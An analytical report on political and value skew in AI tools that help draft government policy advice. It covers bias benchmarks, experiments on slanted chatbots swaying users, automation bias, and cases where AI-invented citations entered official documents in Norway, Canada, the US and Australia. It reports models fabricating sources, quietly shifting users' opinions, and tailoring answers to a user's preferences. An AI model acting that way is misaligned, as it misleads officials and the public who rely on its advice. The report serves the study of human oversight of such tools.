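α measures how much the formula dislikes inequality. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α rises, the lowest rating matters more, and at infinity nothing else counts. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Suppose three jurors rate the road charge 9, 9 and 2, and all rate having no charge 5.

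| α | Charge | No charge | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 5 | Charge |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | Charge |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5 | No charge |
| Infinity | 2 | 5 | No charge |

The jurors' ratings are the same in every row, so whoever sets α decides the result. Setting α is the same kind of choice as setting the elasticity ε in the Green Book's distributional weights.

A more basic objection is that some values can't be traded off against each other at all. Many philosophers believe this, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that parts of their framework are incompatible with it. Someone who thinks no saving for drivers can justify giving a child asthma won't accept any weighting of the two. The council could respect that view by setting a legal limit on pollution and then looking for the fairest way to meet it, but a tool built to balance weighted goals might never suggest this.

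Researchers are also trying to train models to give several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several models representing different communities, and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give several perspectives on its own.

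### Political questionnaires

The oldest tests give a model a questionnaire designed for people. The Political Compass, for example, asks respondents whether they agree with each of 62 statements, then scores their answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Studies using such tests have mostly placed language models on the libertarian left.

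These forced-choice tests require a model to agree or disagree, even if it would normally say that whether a road charge is a good idea depends on the exemptions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that models' answers change with the wording and can differ between multiple-choice and open questions. One study it cites found that models say "no" more readily than "yes". A model with that tendency might reject both "drivers should pay to enter the centre" and "driving into the centre should stay free", and a researcher who asked only one of these would mistake the tendency for an opinion.

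The role given to a model also affects its answers. Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven models 200,000 invented personas, which described people's jobs, backgrounds and interests. Across these personas, the largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the political compass, compared with 14–35% for the smallest. Adding an explicit right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, but a left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economics. An agency's system prompt might assign a role, such as senior transport adviser, so a score for the model tested without that prompt may not describe the agency's tool.

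Even a reliable questionnaire wouldn't settle what "neutral" means. A commenter in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a model that scored in the exact middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism.

### How does a paired-prompt test work?

In a paired-prompt test, evaluators give a model the same task for opposing sides, such as "Argue that the city should introduce a road charge" and "Argue that the city should reject a road charge". If the first answer has three detailed paragraphs and the second has a few bullet points, the model has treated the two sides differently.

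Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for six models on 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics. The tasks included essays, analysis and jokes. The main score is for even-handedness. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains how to calculate it:

1. A grader, itself a language model, reads both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful".
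2. The test records the probability that the grader gives to "similarly helpful".
3. If that probability is above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed.
4. The score is the percentage of pairs that count.

Suppose the probabilities for five pairs are 0.97, 0.81, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.10. Three are above 0.5, so the score is 3 / 5 = 60%. The pair at 0.55 adds as much to the score as the one at 0.97, and the pair at 0.48 adds nothing.

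The score also doesn't show which side got the better answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, so about 81 of its 1,350 pairs were uneven. The score would be the same whether those pairs all favoured one side or half favoured each. This is a serious omission for an agency worried about value skew.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
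| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It also checked the results with other graders, and GPT-5 gave the same verdict as Claude 92% of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only moderate (0.55).

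The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude rated such pairs uneven. The graders applied different standards of neutrality even though they had the same instructions.

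The models were also set up differently. Claude had its public system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that system prompts can make a substantial difference. Organisations that build tools on Claude don't have to use Anthropic's prompt, so scores without it are probably more relevant to them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives such scores for newer models. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and the refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The higher score came from more equal treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for help persuading the user, which have little relevance to an options paper.

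Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee balanced advice, because an official usually sends only one prompt of the pair. If the official asks for the case for a road charge, the model can leave out every objection and still count as even-handed, provided it would argue against the charge just as strongly. Anthropic's test separately measures whether answers acknowledge opposing views, and Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the 2025 results, at only 46%.

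### What did OpenAI's test find?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts: 100 topics, each with five questions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's views
- amplifying the user's slant
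- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so zero isn't a realistic target.

The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, which is encouraging because officials tend to write in that style. They did worse on emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal wording affected them more than strongly conservative wording. The test excluded web search, so it didn't measure whether ChatGPT selects online sources fairly.

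OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That estimate includes answers about things like recipes and computer code, so we can infer little from it about political questions. If 1% of answers were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of those answers were biased. The Decoder pointed out that the framework follows OpenAI's own definitions and was developed mainly for English and the United States.

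GPT-5 had the lowest bias in OpenAI's test, which covered only OpenAI models, but came fifth of six in Anthropic's. Both results could be right, because the tests measure different faults and the models had different settings. But both companies train their models towards the behaviour they test for, which makes a good score on their own test more likely. They also had political reasons to publish good results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released its scores while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

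### Tests closer to real use

Other tests are designed to avoid the limits of questionnaires and of developers' own definitions. IssueBench, by Röttger and colleagues, uses a large set of realistic writing requests. In a test of this kind, researchers might request a blog post, a briefing and a speech about road charges, then record which side each one favours. Bernardelle and colleagues report that IssueBench showed persistent biases across models, and that these biases varied by issue. A single left–right score would hide that variation, so a transport department would learn more from results on road charges and fuel duty than from an average that includes abortion and gun control.

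Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans about the political slant of 24 models, and respondents rated nearly all of them as left-leaning. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that a small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which users trusted more. Asking people to judge slant avoids relying on a developer's definition of bias. But people can perceive a slant in an accurate answer they dislike, and they can't object to an assumption the answer never mentions, such as a discount rate.

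*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions and free healthcare. In each scenario, the pressure to take a position increased over four stages. Three models judged the answers on ten political values, which gave an overall score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges came from the Grok, GPT and Claude families, which were also being tested. Seven models averaged between about +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero.

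Those scores need correcting, because the judges didn't treat zero as neutral. Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, and the judges scored it +15.5 on average. If that is the real midpoint, Claude's score falls from about 25 to 9 and Llama's from 39 to 23, while Grok's moves to −23, about as far to the right as Llama is to the left. The correction is rough because it relies on one balanced answer.

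Role play also made the results more sensitive to wording. In one scenario, a parent has to choose between a daughter's "athletic opportunity" and her "social/moral standing". The researchers reworded each scenario without changing its facts. In later stages, the scores for individual values varied more between versions than when the researchers asked about the issue directly. The scenarios were also designed to make the models take firmer positions, and they did. The results therefore show how a model behaves under pressure to take a side, and an adviser should sometimes resist that pressure.

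### Why can a politically balanced model still have a fixed equity weight?

If the analysis counts every pound equally, the road charge has a net benefit of £50 million − £40 million = £10 million a year. The Green Book's weight for households on half the median income is 2.46, which turns this into a loss:

50 − (10 + 2.46 × 30) = −33.8

A model could pass Anthropic's test on the charge by writing equally good essays for and against it. But if the model counted every pound equally whenever an official asked whether the charge was worth it, it would recommend the charge every time. The paired prompts wouldn't reveal this because they compare how well the model argues for each side, not which assumptions it makes when nobody specifies them.

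Discount rates can go unnoticed in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's 2025 results, but its implied discount rate in Fish and colleagues' experiment was 5.4%, well above Britain's 3%. An official who chooses a politically balanced model therefore still has to choose a discount rate.

Checking only whether a tool reaches the right recommendation isn't enough either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions and reasoning processes with organisations' own policies. In one area, models had similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. Two tools with different equity weights could likewise agree on every past road scheme, because the benefits were so large that any reasonable weight led to the same recommendation, and then disagree on the first close case.

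A better test would vary the values directly. Sorensen and colleagues proposed testing whether a model can follow different trade-offs on request, and in 2024 they knew of no standard test of this for language models. For the road charge, an agency could ask the same question three times. The tool should favour the charge when told to count every pound equally and oppose the charge when told to use a weight of 2.46. When given no weight, it should report which weight it used or show both results. Fish and colleagues found that models usually follow an interest rate the user states, so many would probably pass the first two parts, but the third is closer to how a busy official would ask.

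## Does slanted advice change decisions, and does human review catch it?

In experiments, people who discuss a question with a slanted language model usually end up closer to the model's position, and many don't notice the slant. There is less evidence about officials, and it is more mixed. Some groups of officials and trainees resist bad advice fairly well, but police officers in one experiment followed advice mainly when it matched what they already thought. None of the experiments in this section had officials prepare policy advice with a language model, so applying the results to advisory tools requires some inference.

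### Dividing a budget with a slanted model

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant played a city mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They made a first split, sent it to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final split. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral, and did not tell participants that it might be slanted.

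The largest changes came from people who talked to a model from the other side:

| Change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with conservative model | Republicans with liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both columns, people moved about 8.4% of the budget towards the areas the model favoured, after a conversation of about five messages. But these are changes from each person's first split, and some people might have moved money after talking to any chatbot. Compared with the neutral model, only two of the four changes in each column were significant at the 5% level: education and veterans' services for Democrats, and education and public safety for Republicans.

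The same people also discussed obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a kind of marriage that is harder to end. On topics that conservatives tend to support, the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative model as for Democrats who used the neutral one. For Republicans who used the liberal model, the odds of such a shift were less than half those for Republicans who used the neutral one.

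On topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal model had no measurable extra effect, because the neutral model had already moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction. The neutral model had declined to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass questions. A tool that usually declines to give opinions can therefore still change its users' opinions, probably through the facts it offers when someone asks what a policy is.

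About 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognized the slant, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognizing it protected them. The test was weak, since it compared about 100 people who noticed with about 90 who didn't, and asked them about the slant only after the conversation. People who said they knew more than most about AI were swayed somewhat less, but this is only a correlation, and the difference was clear only for Democrats on conservative topics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who knew about AI or used it often were just as likely to be deceived by it. An agency therefore can't assume that training its staff in AI will help them resist a slanted draft.

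The three versions of the model used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative version's responses put more emphasis on security and the liberal version's on fairness. In a policy paper, this difference would appear as a choice of criteria, so an editor looking for false statements or pushy language would find little to correct.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of one conversation with an ordinary advisory tool, because the researchers told the models which side to support on each topic. The participants also weren't accountable to a real city. But an official might use the same tool every day for years, and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only once, right after the conversation.

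### Writing with a slanted assistant

Officials often use AI to help write texts whose conclusions are supposed to be their own. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 1,506 Americans, who wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of them got suggestions in favor of social media, and the other half got suggestions against it.

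People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in a given sentence. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote noticeably more in the assistant's favour.

Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which researchers usually call small. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Among participants who disagreed with the assistant, only 15% said it lacked expertise.

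Two later experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found the same kind of shift on other political questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people partly persuading themselves when they write a view down. If they are right, an official who writes an options paper with AI may be more easily influenced than a minister who only reads it, and a warning label on the software won't help much.

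### Are these effects unusual?

Slanted text from people also persuades. Bengio and colleagues summarize an experiment on policy issues with 25,982 participants, in which AI-written messages changed agreement by 9 percentage points and human-written ones by 8. In another, with 76,977 participants, the average change after conversations with AI was 12 points. So a slanted model may be no more persuasive than a slanted colleague, though it can talk to many more officials.

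Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. They suggest this is because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, being wrong has consequences, and people hear competing views. The first reason doesn't apply to an advisory tool, because the official asked for the answer, but the other two do. A draft on fuel duty may pass through the finance ministry, a legal team and a sceptical minister, and any of them could undo a slant. Evidence that a slant persuaded the first official therefore doesn't show whether it would survive review.

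### Following the tool or following one's own opinion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed theirs about a third of the time.

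Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), by contrast, found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, though they may still have given its prediction some weight.

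In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice that fits what they already believe. It happened with both sources of advice. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory childcare benefits algorithm had made Dutch officials more careful.

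The best evidence of selective adherence among officials therefore comes from the police. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested Dutch officers with a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgment. Adding explanations did not affect their trust.

Selective adherence does limited damage on factual questions because events can eventually prove an official wrong, but events can't settle a contested trade-off. An official who already wants a road charge can accept a paper that supports it and pick apart one that doesn't, believing they were careful with both, and no later event will show that they should have given clean air less weight.

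A balanced tool doesn't solve this. Suppose a tool supports road charges in half its drafts and opposes them in the other half. A team that likes road charges accepts 90% of the favourable drafts but only 40% of the unfavourable ones. The share of accepted drafts in favour is then:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%

The minister sees papers that mostly support road charges, apparently backed by an impartial tool. Automation bias spreads the tool's slant to everyone who uses it, while selective adherence preserves the department's existing slant and gives it what looks like independent support. The two can also combine, since Bengio and colleagues note that language models often give answers that match the user's stated preferences. If the official's question reveals which option the team prefers, the draft may favour that option, and the official will have less reason to challenge it.

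Selective adherence seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' results, in which people moved towards the views of models that opposed their party. One possible reason is that police officers could compare the advice with their professional experience, while few people have a firm view on how a city should split its spare money. The possible responses also differed, since an officer could reject a recommendation completely, while a participant could move a budget by a few points. If experience explains the difference, officials would be easiest to influence on new or technical questions and hardest to influence on questions their department has argued about for years.

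### Do trained professionals do better than the public?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under who had attended university. Everyone had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to tell whether the advice was right.

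Cadets switched to a wrong answer after AI advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the advice was right in many of the trials. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that training did not reduce distrust of AI. This figure is harder to interpret because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis has 516. Since "following" meant switching,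 a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice.

The lower rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. Cadets did much better than the public in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%), and the public took the test in 2022, three years earlier. The task also had a right answer that a careful cadet could find by checking the shape of a wing against a guide. No such guide exists for deciding how much a poorer driver's £10 should count.

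### Does a rule requiring human oversight help?

Many governments allow algorithms only if a person oversees them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such laws, proposals and official guidelines. They took one of three approaches: restricting decisions made "solely" by a machine, requiring that a person be able to override it, or demanding "meaningful" human involvement. An advisory tool automatically complies with the first kind of policy, because an official always makes the decision. Most of the evidence Green discusses concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether a judge releases a defendant before trial.

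Green argues that people can't do the checking these policies assign to them. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and often trust a system more when it gives an explanation, even if the advice is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

The second part of the argument is that when oversight fails but the rule requiring it stays in place, the rule makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it. In policy advice, an adviser whose name is on a submission may have to answer for a slant that came from a supplier's post-training, which the adviser could neither see nor change.

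Green gives the 2016 case *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* as an example of false comfort. The state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to justify any changes it does make. The same argument applies to a department that describes its tool as "only an aid".

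Some evidence suggests that human review can catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous algorithmic scores. Green acknowledges this finding but cites more studies with worse results. The cadets and the Dutch civil servants also did better than Green's account suggests, and reviewers of Consult changed its themes for roughly 27–40% of responses. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. Policy advice often involves all three, so the effect of review probably varies a lot between a rushed briefing and a paper that will face a parliamentary committee.

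A deeper objection is that much of Green's evidence measures accuracy. It can show that judges make predictions worse when they override an algorithm, because a defendant either returns to court or doesn't. But a minister who rejects a tool's recommendation because he or she gives poorer drivers more weight than the tool did is making a value judgment, which can't be scored as a prediction. The public elected someone to make that choice, so the minister's review has a purpose even if it never improves accuracy.

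But one of Green's findings weakens this defence. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. People generally don't realize they do this. A benefit-cost ratio at the top of a paper might similarly lead a minister to give money more weight relative to fairness. The minister is supposed to correct the tool's weights, but the paper may already have influenced the minister's judgment.

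### Why is a false citation easier to catch than a missing option?

A false citation is visible on the page, so a reviewer can look it up and find out whether the document exists. The check takes a few minutes and doesn't require an opinion about road charges.

When a policy paper leaves out an option, the reviewer has no statement about it to check. If a paper compares a full road charge with no charge, every sentence in it can be true even though it never mentions a charge with a discount for low-income drivers. The reviewer has to think of the discount independently while the paper directs attention to the other two choices. Adding it might take days of new analysis. In Bengio and colleagues' example, people checking labels corrected fewer errors when correction took more work, even though the work was small.

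Researchers who study automation distinguish between acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no alert. An option missing from an AI's advice is a problem of the second kind. Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment could measure only the first kind, so the cadets' good results don't show whether they would notice what an AI had left out.

A tilted weight can survive even a thorough check of the numbers. In the earlier road charge example, let w be the weight on the poorer drivers' £30 million loss. The charge breaks even when:

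50 − 10 − 30w = 0, so w = 1.33

A lower weight favours the charge, and a higher one counts against it. A reviewer can confirm all three amounts and check the addition without learning that the recommendation depends on a weight the paper never states. If the paper states the weight, the reviewer can quickly find the break-even point.

One policy paper rarely proves that a tool has a value skew, because a reasonable analyst might have weighed the competing values the same way. The skew shows only across many papers. Suppose a balanced tool would favour the cheaper option in 50% of close cases and a skewed tool would do so in 60%. A reviewer would need about 200 comparable papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An official who reviews one draft at a time, however carefully, is very unlikely to notice it.

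## What went wrong in early deployments?

The best-known failures involve made-up sources. In 2025, governments in Norway, Canada, the United States and Australia published policy documents that cited research nobody had written. People outside government found the errors, and the officials responsible usually said their conclusions still stood. None of these scandals began with skewed weighting or a missing policy option, but perhaps only because nobody was in a position to notice such a problem.

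The evidence that AI caused the errors is much firmer in some cases than in others.

| Document | Who exposed the errors | Evidence of AI use | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School closure plan, Tromsø | University staff | Officials admitted it | Withdrawn, but work on a new plan continued |
| Education plan, Newfoundland and Labrador | Journalists at CBC | A minister denied it, then the department blamed AI | Taken offline for correction |
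| "Make America Healthy Again" report, US | Journalists at NOTUS | Strong signs, but no official confirmation | References replaced, substance defended |
| Deloitte's welfare review, Australia | A university researcher | Deloitte disclosed it | References corrected, recommendations kept |

### Tromsø's school closures

Tromsø, a city in northern Norway, had to cut hundreds of millions of kroner from its budget to avoid state control of its finances. In February 2025 its administration proposed closing eight schools and put the plan out for consultation. The trade-off was contested because closing a small school saves money but lengthens some children's journeys.

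PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality commissioned, explains how the false sources got in. The project team already had a text about school size. Someone had ChatGPT summarize it and then asked for sources to support it, and ChatGPT supplied seven that didn't exist.

The team could have caught this when somebody asked in a comment on the working document whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody was responsible for following up. The deadline then moved forward by two days, and senior managers received the documents on a Friday for a presentation the next Monday.

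Staff at the University of Tromsø found the problem when they tried to look up the sources for their own consultation response. According to SKUP (2026), three school researchers did most of the checking and gave the results to two newspapers, which published them on 27 March. Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025) reported that only seven of the 18 listed sources could be traced. PwC confirmed that seven of the others were invented, and the remaining four may have been real but badly cited. Peder Haug, a professor whose name appeared on an invented book, said such a book would almost have to be an argument against centralizing schools.

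The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal, though it said it still needed a new school structure. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reported that the director responsible for education stepped down.

PwC concluded that the invented sources hadn't affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That decision explains well why the plan closed schools, but not why it closed those eight. The council had also told officials to consider the quality of teaching, children's contact with others their own age and the city's finances, and PwC found that the proposal never showed how its writers had weighed these. They spent a lot of time on a scoring matrix but didn't use it for the final plan, and PwC couldn't tell what had decided the outcome. That makes it hard to be confident that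 ChatGPT had no influence on it.

The local newspaper iTromsø thinks ChatGPT's role was much larger. The municipality refused to release its chat logs until the County Governor, who hears such appeals, decided that Norway's freedom of information law covers them. The newspaper then received several hundred pages. In *Skolen min*, their account of the investigation, Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) say the project leader told ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. They also list an article whose headline says someone had asked ChatGPT which schools could close.

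Their account calls for some caution because they wrote it as an entry for a journalism prize, and it is inconsistent about whether ChatGPT generated all of the report or only part of it. PwC, which also had the logs, described a narrower use. But asking which schools could close is much more important than asking for references, because any answer has to weigh cost, travel time and teaching quality. The headline doesn't show whether officials followed the answer.

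### Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan

On 28 August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a ten-year vision for schools and universities with 110 "calls to transformation" (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). Two weeks later, the broadcaster CBC reported that the accord contained at least 15 citations of sources that didn't exist (quoted in Price, *Canada*, 2025). Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) traced one of them, a film called *Schoolyard Games*, to a university style guide that had made it up to show students how to format a citation.

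The education minister, Bernard Davis, denied that AI had played any part, calling it "preposterous" to think that someone could ask AI for a 118-page accord with 450 citations (VOCM, 2025). This was a weak defence, because people can write a report themselves and use AI only for the references, which is roughly what PwC described in Tromsø. Davis also pointed out that only about 3% of the citations were false, and said the document was still credible.

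The two academics who led the work said the errors must have appeared after they submitted the report to the government, according to FIPA's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. The education department later abandoned the minister's position. In The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*, the department calls the citations "generated by AI" and unacceptable. This confirms that somebody used AI, but not who did or whether they used it for anything besides references.

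The department took the plan offline, hired a research and editing firm to review the references, and promised a new draft and strict human checks on any future use of AI in government. But the province had a new governing party by then, and the premier's office said it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*.

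### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health that was meant to guide later policy. On 29 May the news site NOTUS reported that some of the studies cited in the report didn't exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as the lead author of one of them, confirmed that neither she nor her colleagues had written it.

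Accounts differ on how many of the papers cited in the MAHA report do not exist. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* says NOTUS listed seven non-existent papers and the New York Times found two more. PolitiFact counts four of the first seven as non-existent and says the other three citations misdescribed the articles' findings.

The White House blamed "formatting issues" and started replacing the references the same day. Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) reports that five of the fabricated citations were replaced with completely different ones. If an official can replace the study cited for a claim within hours without changing the claim, the original study probably wasn't the reason for making it. The BMJ adds that the corrections introduced new errors and that the administration soon stopped recording its changes.

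Officials never confirmed that anyone had used AI to produce the MAHA report. The White House press secretary declined to comment, and the health department didn't answer PolitiFact's questions. The best evidence of AI use is a tag in several of the report's web links that researchers associate with OpenAI's software, according to iAfrica's account of Washington Post reporting. Officials later removed the tags. BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report* quotes Ivan Oransky, who co-founded a site that tracks withdrawn research, as saying that the errors were typical of generative AI but that he didn't know whether anyone had used it. It seems very likely that someone used an OpenAI product to find or format references. There is no similar evidence about who or what wrote the conclusions.

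The report also misused real studies. Fortune (2025) relays a complaint from Mariana Figueiro, whose research the report cited on screen time and children's sleep, although the study's participants were college students. This kind of error took more work to discover because looking up the title would have turned up a genuine paper. A reader had to open the paper, or a journalist had to call the researcher, to find the mistake. People also make this kind of error without AI.

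### Deloitte's welfare review

In Australia, the employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automatically penalizes people on benefits who miss their obligations. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found up to 20 errors in the review. They included references to academic work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The quotation was a serious error because the review was partly meant to check whether the system followed the law.

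Deloitte published a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure service, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said that the substance and the recommendations hadn't changed. The department may be right, since a consultant can support a sound conclusion badly. But the government had paid for reasons as well as conclusions, and it wouldn't have learned that some of the reasons were made up if an outside expert hadn't read the footnotes.

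### Using AI to remove and write rules

Two American plans were much more ambitious. The cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The Department of Transportation reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. The legal scholar Jordan Ascher discusses both plans in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) and says that any proposal to automate most of a rulemaking task deserves "extreme skepticism".

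The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE's tool was supposed to review about 200,000 regulations and identify those the law no longer required. Using this legal test to choose rules for removal also involves a value judgment, because Congress often allows an agency to regulate without ordering it to. Suppose a safety rule costs companies $10 million a year and prevents injuries worth $50 million, and no statute requires it. An ordinary benefit-cost analysis would favor keeping the rule, but under DOGE's test it would be listed for removal, and the injuries it prevents would not count at that stage.

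The target of cutting 50% of the rules was another value judgment, because it was set before anyone had examined them. A model could answer every legal question correctly and still produce a list that reflects these choices. This wouldn't be value skew in the sense used here, since the tool's users made the choices. But a reader who never sees the instructions could mistake the list for a neutral legal finding.

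The legal answers may also be wrong. A housing department employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in several cases. Its answers are hard to check. Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a model where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, for example, but would struggle to confirm that it fits every relevant one. To confirm that no law requires a rule, a lawyer has to search for a requirement the tool may have missed, which could take as long as the original work.

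The scale makes this worse, because a lawyer who spent just one hour on each of 100,000 rules would need about 56 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. Ascher thinks an agency should generate no more text with AI than people can properly review. Under that limit, DOGE would have needed a large legal staff or a much smaller target.

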